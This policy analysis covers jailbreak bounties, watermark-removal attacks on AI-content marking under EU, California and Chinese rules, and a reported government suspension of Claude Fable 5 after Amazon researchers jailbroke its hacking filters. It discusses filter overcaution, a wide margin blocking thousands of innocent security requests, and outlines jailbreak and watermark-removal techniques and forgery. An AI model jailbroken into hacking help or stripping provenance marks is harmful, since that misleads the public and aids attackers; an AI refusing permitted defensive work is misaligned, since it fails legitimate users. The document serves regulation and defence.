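Anthropic makes such a promise in its bounty policy for software flaws. The company decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and researchers may not demand payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw. Anthropic supports their right to publish eventually, but they must first wait for its written confirmation. These terms are more generous than those in the confidentiality agreement for its jailbreak bounty.

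The promise doesn't fully protect people who test safeguards. It covers research on "vulnerabilities", but the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher can't be sure that the word includes them. The rules also forbid tools that generate substantial traffic. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's filters took 660,000 queries, so an independent researcher who tried to repeat it might have no protection. A company's promise not to sue also binds only that company, so a prosecutor could still bring charges.

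### What a regulator could require

A regulator shouldn't accept a bounty in place of hired testers, because a bounty doesn't oblige anyone to test the part of the system that most needs it. In *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls bounties a reasonable addition to a security programme but no substitute for one. A rule could still require a bounty after release, because it can run for as long as the model is on sale, after hired testers have finished their work.

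The minimum reward should be based on the attack budget. If the safeguard must hold against somebody who spends $20,000, and a capable entrant has about a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize has to be at least $80,000 to justify the attempt. OpenAI's $50,000 would be too low to justify spending that much. The developer could instead offer a smaller prize and pay selected entrants for their time, which would also give the regulator a reliable count of the hours they worked.

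The bounty's scope should cover every way customers can use the model, and the developer should have to pay for partial and narrow jailbreaks as well as universal ones. Opening the bounty to everyone is riskier, because it means giving out a list of dangerous questions and rewarding people for getting them answered. Anthropic dealt with this in its first bounty by choosing questions whose answers weren't themselves hazardous. A regulator could require a public bounty with such questions and a private one, for vetted people, with the questions that matter most. Someone other than the developer should hear appeals, since a developer that rejects a report avoids both paying the reward and being embarrassed.

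Developers should also have to publish null results in enough detail for others to interpret them: how many people took part and for how long, the best partial result, the version they attacked, and the share of harmless requests that version blocked. Sharma and colleagues reported nearly all of this without revealing a usable jailbreak. They estimated hours from usage records and paid participants $50 for each survey about how long they had spent. Confidentiality agreements could still keep the prompts secret, but not the fact that somebody had won, and the regulator should see everything.

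Finally, a law could protect researchers who follow published rules, whether or not they have joined a bounty. It would need to name jailbreaks, allow automated testing up to a stated volume, and prevent developers from closing researchers' accounts in retaliation. In return, researchers would report what they find to the developer, keep dangerous answers private, and wait a fixed period before publishing. A court or the regulator, not the developer, would decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

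## Watermark removal and the duty to mark AI content

Someone trying to remove a watermark already has the marked image or text and can work on it on their own computer for as long as they like. The AI company usually can't see this happening, so it can't close the attacker's account as it could if they were attacking its chatbot. The laws that require AI companies to mark their content barely describe this kind of attacker.

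### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

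Article 50 does not specify an attacker or any edits. A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), is more specific. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July 2026, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. The Commission has also approved guidelines on Article 50, but they apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

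For most content the code requires two layers of marking. The first is signed metadata, a note attached to the file that records its AI origin. Anyone can remove the note by taking a screenshot, but forging one in the provider's name requires the provider's private key. The second layer is a watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

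The code treats ordinary edits and deliberate attacks separately. Marks must survive "typical processing operations", such as compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. The code doesn't specify how strong these edits may be, so a provider could test a crop of 1% or of 50%. It lists copying, removal, regeneration and modification as deliberate attacks, but each provider chooses which of them are "plausible real-world threats". It doesn't specify the attacker's budget or number of tries, or the detection rate needed to pass. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers use their own.

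Providers must also measure resistance to deliberate attack by whether their system can detect tampering with a mark. This makes sense for a mark that an attacker has altered, but not for one that has been removed completely, because the detector then cannot distinguish the image from one that never had a mark.

California and China have comparable rules. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large providers, starting August 2, 2026, to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. China's 2025 labelling measures require a hidden label in the file's metadata, encourage watermarks as well, and forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. Neither text describes an attacker the marks must withstand or lists the edits they must survive.

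### How a watermark works

A common way to watermark text is to use a secret key to pick out half the vocabulary as "green" words. The model slightly favours green words as it writes. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the green words.

Suppose a 200-word answer contains 130 green words. Unmarked text would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the detector's score is

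$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 4.2.$$

If the words are independent, unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times. The provider has to choose the score at which the detector reports a mark, and this choice also determines how much work it takes to remove one. The table assumes that the attacker replaces words at random, without knowing which are green:

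| Detector reports a mark above | False detections | Words to replace in a 200-word text | Words to replace in a 1,000-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 1 in 20 | 61% | 83% |
| 4 | About 1 in 30,000 | 6% | 58% |

A university that checks thousands of essays can't use a detector that wrongly flags one in 20 human-written essays. But if it sets a stricter threshold, someone can get a short watermarked text past the detector by changing a dozen words. A claim that a watermark "survives paraphrasing" therefore means little without the false-detection rate and the length of the text.

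Image generators often start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. A provider can hide a mark in the noise, and the detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the original noise. Other schemes add the mark to a finished picture, so they also work on ordinary photographs.

Unlike a chatbot's filter, a watermark has a secret key, which the provider can change for new content. In their survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that attackers may know everything except the key. But keeping the key secret doesn't stop attackers from removing a watermark.

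### Removal as a game

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define removal by a game, much as cryptographers define secure encryption:

1. The provider picks a secret key and uses it to set up a watermarked model.
2. The model answers a prompt, for example by writing an essay.
3. The attacker sees the prompt and the essay, and produces a new version.
4. The attacker wins if the detector finds no mark and the new version is at least as good an answer to the prompt.

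A *strong* watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without significantly reducing the content's quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. The EU code's list of ordinary edits corresponds to a weak watermark, and its clause on deliberate attacks corresponds to something closer to a strong one.

The new version, without the watermark, has to be as good as the marked one, but it needn't be similar. A student hiding the use of AI needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes a different argument. Someone faking a photograph of a politician has less freedom, because the image must still show the same politician in the same scene. Researchers who test image watermarks therefore usually limit how far the new image may differ from the marked one.

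The attacker's access also matters:

| Access | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| No detector | Alter the content and hope that the mark has gone |
| Detector queries | Keep trying until the detector finds nothing |
| Many marked samples | Study how the scheme places its marks |
| Secret key | Check privately for a mark, and in many schemes put a valid one on anything |

Suppose a removal tool works on one in ten independent tries. An attacker with a detector can check each result and will need ten tries on average, while an attacker without one can't tell which try worked. The EU code requires providers to offer their detectors free of charge, and to the general public wherever the public may see the content. This is sensible because a watermark is of little use if nobody can check it, but it means that a compliance test should normally give the attacker a detector too. The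 code encourages providers to limit the rate of queries and lets them restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts.

A watermark can be undetectable without the key and still be easy to remove. In *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has no key but can collect many marked images. They looked at watermarks hidden in the starting noise, including one designed so that nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones. To remove the mark, an attacker who chose which parts of the noise to change needed up to 15 times less distortion than one who changed it at random.

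Lee and colleagues also propose a defence that scrambles the noise with a second secret. They prove that, under certain conditions, no efficient attacker can then do better than someone who adds random noise. Nobody has a proof of this kind for a chatbot's filter. But the watermark proof covers only attackers who move the starting noise a limited distance, not those who can make larger changes while keeping the picture good.

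### Why strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang and colleagues prove that no strong watermark can exist if the attacker can judge whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the old one, and can make small random changes, such as replacing a few words, that preserve the quality at least some of the time. Repeated changes of this kind must also be able to turn any good answer into any other reasonably quickly.

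The proof then goes as follows:

1. A detector that rarely flags unmarked content can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt.
2. The attacker makes a small random change to the marked answer, keeps it if the quality hasn't fallen, and otherwise discards it. They do this over and over.
3. These changes amount to a random walk among the good answers. After enough steps, where the attacker ends up no longer depends on where they started, so the text retains no trace of the key.
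4. To the detector, the result is like any other unmarked answer. If the detector's false-detection rate is 1%, the attacker wins 99% of the time.

The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or even the name of the watermarking scheme. They can use a weaker model than the one they are attacking to generate candidate changes.

The first assumption is easy to accept, because judging an essay is usually easier than writing one, and the attacker can ask the watermarked model itself to grade its output. The second is more debatable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider can hide a mark only if a prompt has many good answers. If a maths problem has a single correct solution in a fixed format, neither the provider nor the attacker can change the answer. So wherever there is room for a watermark, there are other good answers, but small changes may not always lead to them, or may do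 so slowly.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarking schemes for text, using Llama 2. The detectors' average scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the detection threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 compared the new texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. Its scores averaged between −0.07 and −0.09, so the quality had fallen only slightly, though these averages cover only successful attacks.

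The theorem doesn't establish how much removal costs. A watermark that cost $1,000 per image to remove would be consistent with it, as long as a patient attacker could eventually remove the mark. The theorem also doesn't apply to weak watermarks, so a provider can still promise that a mark will survive specific, named edits. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are useful for making cheating and misinformation less convenient, but don't expect them to stop a determined attacker.

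### How much damage a mark can survive

Three of the researchers who proved the theorem later helped work out a numerical limit. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) treats the mark as a string of bits hidden in the content. Suppose an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. About half the tosses will match the old bit, so about half the bits change, and the resulting string is purely random. A detector that doesn't raise false alarms has to treat a random string as unmarked, so it can't also recognise this one as a damaged mark.

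No watermark made of bits can therefore be reliable once an attacker is able to change more than half of them. If the mark uses an alphabet of *q* symbols instead, the limit is

$$1 - \frac{1}{q},$$

which is 75% for four symbols. More computing power doesn't help the provider, and neither does tolerating more false alarms: a detector that flagged half of all random strings would still miss about half of the marks damaged in this way. Below the limit, Francati and colleagues show that a reliable code does exist.

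The limit applies to hidden bits, and an edit that people can hardly see may change many of them. Francati and colleagues tested a research watermark for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The mark survived blurring, noise, colour changes and heavy compression, which never flipped more than about 34% of the bits, even when they visibly degraded the picture. But trimming a narrow border and enlarging the picture to its original size flipped about half of the bits. With this edit, the decoder failed in all of more than 1,000 tests, although the pictures looked almost the same as before.

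The EU code lists cropping and resizing among ordinary edits. On its own, this watermark would presumably fail the code's easier requirement even without a deliberate attack. The result also shows that a tester can't tell ordinary edits from deliberate removal by the method used, because the same crop may come from someone tidying up a picture or someone hiding its origin.

### What removal costs now

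In 2024, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a watermark-removal contest called Erasing the Invisible. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the attackers who knew which watermarking method they faced removed marks more effectively than those who didn't.

A provider can no longer count on attackers not knowing which watermarking method it uses. Bulychev and colleagues trained a program to identify the method from a single image, with 88% to 95% accuracy. They then removed watermarks by adding another on top. They assume the attacker is an ordinary internet user with freely available tools and no detector.

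The experiments used six watermarks as attacks on eight, with two sets of images, for 96 combinations. Under the best attack for each, five of the eight marks became almost undetectable at a false-detection rate of 1%. The two most resistant marks kept a detection rate of at least 50% under every attack. For marks that carry a message, the full procedure reduced the share of bits the detector read correctly by 25% to 48%. Some of these schemes can't recover the message once accuracy falls below about 90%, so even a 25% reduction can make the message unrecoverable.

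Applying the same marking method a second time was usually the most effective attack on marks added to finished pictures. A provider that keeps its marking tool private is therefore less exposed, though the EU code encourages companies to share tools and use open standards. Adding a new mark is also risky for someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph, because another company's detector may recognise it.

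*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster attack, again by someone with no access to the detector. The attacker uses a public image generator to weaken the link between a picture and the noise it started from. Across nine watermarking schemes, the attack reduced the average share of watermark bits read correctly to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. A single-pass version takes half a second per image. Both versions succeeded every time against SynthID-Image, Google's commercial watermark.

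Removing the watermarks from a million images would take about 139 hours on a suitable graphics chip. At $1 an hour, an invented but plausible rental price, that would cost $139, excluding the one-time cost of inventing the method and training the program. An older attack, UnMarker, took more than ten minutes per image in the same comparison.

Results for the same attack can also conflict. Cao and colleagues describe UnMarker as ineffective against watermarks hidden in the starting noise. But in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) ran it on 186 images with that kind of watermark, and it removed every mark. Differences in settings or in the particular watermark might explain the conflict. Before accepting a provider's claim that a known attack doesn't work, a regulator should have somebody run the attack on the provider's own system.

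### Removal can leave traces

Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that most removal experiments use too easy a definition of success. Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the image to pass as ordinary. If the removal leaves a recognisable pattern in the pixels, an investigator may still be suspicious.

They trained a separate detector to recognise the output of each of six removal methods. Each caught at least 99% of the images its method had processed, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. For five of the methods, they then took 150 marked images each and counted how many outputs passed three tests at once:

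| Removal method | Mark removed | Close enough to the original | Escaped the trace detector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Next Frame Prediction Attack | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk from *Watermarks in the Sand* | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 images passed all three. The last row also shows how the impossibility theorem applies to images in practice. The random walk always removed the mark, but fewer than half of the images stayed close enough to the original. The theorem requires the new image to be as good as the old one, and these attackers also needed it to look the same.

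This is encouraging for providers, but the detectors had trained on thousands of outputs from the method they were looking for, which a real investigator may not have. MarkNull wasn't among the six, although Cao and colleagues built their own detector for it. Ordinary recompression also weakens the traces. After UnMarker images were saved as JPEGs at a quality setting of 75, an earlier version of the detector caught 74.5% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 28% at 0.1%.

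Attackers can adapt to a trace detector, just as they do to a chatbot's defences. In one experiment, Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted the output of a removal method and fooled a fixed detector 99.97% of the time. A newly trained detector then distinguished the adjusted images from clean ones perfectly. The investigator can therefore learn to detect the new output, but only after getting enough examples of it to train on.

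Removing a watermark doesn't always leave traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, in an idealised model, a remover could replace the detail that carries the mark with fresh detail like that in clean images, leaving nothing to detect. Nobody knows how to build such a remover for a real image generator. But someone who erases a mark by cropping and resizing leaves only the traces of those edits, which many pictures edited for ordinary reasons also have.

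False alarms limit the usefulness of traces of watermark removal, because very few images have had a mark removed. If people had removed marks from one in 10,000 images on a platform, a detector that catches 99% of these with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100 images for each one it caught. A trace can justify a closer look at a suspicious image, but platforms shouldn't delete images automatically because of one. The EU code makes this kind of detection optional because its drafters didn't consider the technology mature enough.

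### Forged marks

An attacker may also want to add a mark where it doesn't belong. Cao and colleagues warn that somebody could copy a valid mark from a legitimate image onto a harmful one, making it look as if a particular company's model had produced it. Bulychev and colleagues found that a watermark they added on top of an existing one remained readable, usually perfectly, so whoever marks an image last can dispute who made it. They didn't forge a mark under another provider's secret key, which would be harder.

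People can discredit a real photograph without forging a watermark. Suppose a journalist publishes a genuine photograph of a minister taking a bribe. The minister's supporters could upload it to an AI editor, ask for a trivial change to the sky, and circulate the result with a valid AI mark. The mark would be correct, because AI did alter the picture, but many people would conclude that the whole scene was fake. A more robust watermark would make this trick more reliable.

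The EU code's two layers help against different attacks. Signed metadata is easy to strip but very hard to forge, while a watermark is harder to strip but may be easier to copy. The code also encourages providers to record what kind of change their system made, and lets detectors show which part of a picture is AI-made. For the minister's photograph, a detector that reported "sky altered" would be far more useful than one that reported "AI".

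### What a rule can reasonably demand

A fixed test suite suits ordinary edits, because somebody who crops a holiday photo isn't adapting to the detector. The rule should state how strong each edit may be and how often the mark must survive it. For example, it could require the detector to find the mark in 95% of images after a crop of up to 10%, JPEG compression at quality 75, or a screenshot. The suite should also test combined edits, since people often crop a picture and then post it on a site that compresses it.

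A rule can require the provider to measure how much it costs to remove its mark deliberately and to publish the result, but it can't require a mark that nobody can remove. Independent testers would use the best available attacks, with access to the public detector if there is one. They would report the share of marks removed, the cost per image, the cost of developing the attack and the loss of image quality. It is probably too early to set a minimum removal cost for images. If half a second of computing can defeat a leading commercial watermark, even a minimum of ten cents per image might be too high for any current system to meet. Published measurements would at least stop people from treating a missing mark as proof that a picture is real.

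The cap on false detections should apply to all the detectors that people use together. The EU code requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together in some way by 2 February 2027, so one search may soon check a picture against many companies' marks. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag one picture in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them flags a genuine photograph is

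$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 2\%.$$

To keep the combined rate at one in 10,000, each of the 20 would need a rate of about one in 200,000. Providers would have to show this on human-made content that they hadn't used to develop the detector. They would also have to pass the removal tests at the same threshold, since a provider could otherwise use a strict threshold in one test and a lenient one in the other.

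The rule should require a separate test for forgery, because a provider could pass every removal test with a mark that anyone can copy. Testers could receive many marked samples and the public tools, but not the key, and try to make a photograph of their own pass as the provider's output. The rule should set a separate limit on how often they succeed.

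## Deciding which successful attacks count as failure

After an attack on a watermark, the detector either finds the watermark or doesn't, so a rule can set the percentage of attacked watermarks it must still find. Successful jailbreaks vary much more. One might give a user working ransomware, and another a hint that is already in a textbook. A specification therefore needs a *pass condition*, which defines which successful attacks count as failure when the attacker stays within the limits.

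Requiring a safeguard to stop every attack isn't workable. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show that an attacker with a month and $20,000 would find a prompt that gets through, so a rule can still require a filter to withstand attackers with limited time and money. But skilled testers nearly always get something out of a model, and in June 2026 the US government had to decide how much should count as failure.

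### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so its filters had to stop the public from using the same hacking abilities.

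Amazon researchers soon got past those filters. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* describes calls from Amazon to Washington just before the government acted, and reports that it was unclear whether officials had asked for the tests.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. IBTimes UK reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended access for all users because it couldn't check their nationality in that time.

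"Any foreign national" is a poor description of an attacker, since it covers a German hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Officials seem to have chosen export controls for speed. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* says they saw the controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release.

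The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but there is a reasonable case for acting on a small break. A filter that lets a forbidden request through in its first week may let worse ones through the next. Unlike a suspension, an attack on a hospital or a power grid can't be reversed.

Anthropic replied that the break was narrow and had given the researchers nothing new. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company argued that if governments recalled models for findings like this, nobody could release a new one.

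Some outside experts agreed. According to an account on Willison's weblog, Anthropic gave a copy of the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Resilient Cyber names her among those who saw the behaviour as routine defensive work. A critique that Willison quoted on June 16 went further, arguing that the prompts "worked because they were defensive requests". On this view, a developer couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

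Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that Amazon's results were harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. To find out, testers would have to try it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it described covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not cover variations on the technique Amazon reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.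 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The new filter may not have added much security. When it blocks a request, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

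### The safety margin

Whether Amazon's finding was a failure depends partly on why Fable 5 was blocking such requests in the first place. Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate professionals |
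| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying for a certificate | Allow |

The filter can't always distinguish these categories, so Anthropic has it block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a *safety margin* and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

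A wide margin can block many innocent requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send a million security-related requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the filter misses 5% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the innocent ones. With a wide margin, it misses 1% and blocks 8%. The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks about 70,000 more innocent ones, or roughly 1,750 for each extra harmful request it stops. That might be justified if the harmful requests could shut down a hospital, but not if the attackers can simply use another model.

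Much of this burden falls on people who defend computer systems. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, the filter switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models refuse security requests inconsistently. It proposes judging each request by its technical content and letting organisations adjust how strict the model is. A hospital's security team could then have a narrower margin than an anonymous user.

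The margin also complicates counting jailbreaks. Suppose one developer blocks all searches for software flaws and another blocks none. Someone who tricks the first model into finding a simple flaw has jailbroken it, but someone who gets the same flaw from the second model has not, because that model allows the request. If every bypass counts as a failure, the first developer can improve its record by blocking less.

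A pass condition should therefore depend on what the attacker obtained, not merely on whether they got past a filter. But a developer could abuse this too, by claiming after each embarrassing break that the request was only in the margin. The developer should have to define the margin before testing starts. Anthropic published its detailed lists for Fable 5 only once the model was back on sale.

### Narrow and universal breaks

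Anthropic calls a jailbreak *minor* if it reaches only the safety margin, *narrow harmful* if it unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and *universal* if it unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The company classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

A law could count only universal jailbreaks as failures. This would spare developers from recalling a model over every small gap. It also has some logic, because a cyberattack often takes several steps, and a jailbreak that helps with only one leaves the attacker to do the rest.

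But a narrow jailbreak can still be disastrous. One that gets a model to find a single unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use may be all an attacker needs. Several narrow jailbreaks can also be as useful to an attacker as a universal one. If five jailbreaks each unblock a different fifth of the tasks on a list, an attacker who has all five can complete the whole list.

A rule that used the word "universal" would also need a numerical threshold for it. FAR.AI's threshold is 75% of requests in an area, so a technique that works on 74% doesn't count. In its bounty for biology jailbreaks, Anthropic requires a technique to work "across a wide range of queries" and judges the results at its own discretion. That is acceptable for awarding a prize, but a court would need a more precise standard. A better measure would be how many listed tasks a team completes within its budget, using as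 many techniques as it likes.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
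| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

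The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the examples of a public prompt that switches off the safeguards for many kinds of attack, which gets CJS-4, and a textbook attack on a database, which gets CJS-0.

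Graders can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough on its own, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

The scale treats skill at hacking and skill at jailbreaking separately. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a hacking expert, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the user must be at prompting. This improves on company frameworks, which usually describe only the person who benefits from the model's help. The separate scores for ease and discoverability also resemble the smart-card industry's distinction between repeating an attack and finding it.

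Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

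### When rivals set the baseline

Comparing a model's help with what current tools offer avoids pointless blocking. If every free scanner can find a flaw, a model that refuses to find it inconveniences defenders without slowing attackers down. For the same reason, recalling a model makes little sense if users can get identical help elsewhere.

But the available tools include other companies' models, so a developer's duty shrinks when its rivals are careless. Suppose two companies release models on the same day, and users can jailbreak either one into finding flaws that no earlier tool could find. Each company can point to the other's model and score its own jailbreak at zero. Neither jailbreak then counts as serious on this scale, even though attackers have gained a great deal.

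This could easily happen, since Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, Fable 5's safeguards matter only for requests that Grok can't fulfill.

A rule could reduce the problem by counting only the help that other models give without a jailbreak. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would pass this test, since Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws without one. Downloadable models would still lower the baseline, because their users can remove the refusals.

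The older company policies and SB 53 avoid the problem by comparing a model with what was available in 2021 or with sources other than AI. But a fixed baseline can require a company to block help that has since become available everywhere. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, calls the choice of baseline an open question. A regulator could use a fixed baseline to decide how strong a new model's safeguards must be, and a current one to decide how urgently a developer must respond to a particular jailbreak.

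*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the security company 0DIN, instead gives a jailbreak a higher score, on a scale from 0 to 10, if it works on more vendors' models. That suits a regulator who wants to know how much danger the public faces, but Anthropic's baseline is better for deciding whether to act against a single company.

Capability gain also depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same model creates different levels of risk depending on whether its user is a novice, a trained expert or a state programme. Anthropic gives its top score for helping experts. But a jailbreak that doesn't help experts could still turn many novices into competent criminals, so a grader needs to know which attacker the rule is meant to address.

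### What adding the scores can hide

Suppose, for illustration, that each axis runs from 0 to 4, and that graders score these invented jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds one unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use, after months of expert work | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives slight help with many routine attacks, using a prompt from a public forum | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
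| The same prompt, once free tools can do as much | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The hospital flaw scores much lower than the forum prompt, though most people would want the developer to deal with the flaw first. Graders could raise its level at their discretion, and Anthropic's draft cites a case like this as a reason to do so. But if scoring the most dangerous cases properly depends on discretion, the calculated score is a poor trigger for legal action.

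There is a better argument for adding scores than this example suggests. The total harm from a jailbreak is roughly the harm per use, multiplied by the number of tasks it works on and the number of people who can use it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{harm}) \approx \log(\text{harm per use}) + \log(\text{tasks}) + \log(\text{users}).$$

Adding points would make sense if each point stood for, say, a tenfold increase. But Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", so the points don't have such an exact meaning. The formula also assumes that harm comes from many people using a jailbreak many times. But a state-backed team may need only one flaw, and it won't be put off by months of work.

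The forum prompt shows a different weakness. If its capability gain falls from one point to zero, its total falls from 13 to zero, so a dispute over one point can decide the whole score. The argument over Fable 5 was such a dispute. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models implies a capability gain of zero, which would have made Amazon's finding CJS-0. An official who gave it one point would also have had to count how easy the technique was to use and how quickly word of it was spreading.

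### Lessons from CVSS

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a model for its scale. Software companies have used CVSS for about two decades to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's scale measures what a jailbreak adds, not how dangerous the flaw is, so finding Log4Shell with a jailbroken model would now get CJS-0 even though the flaw has a CVSS score of 10.

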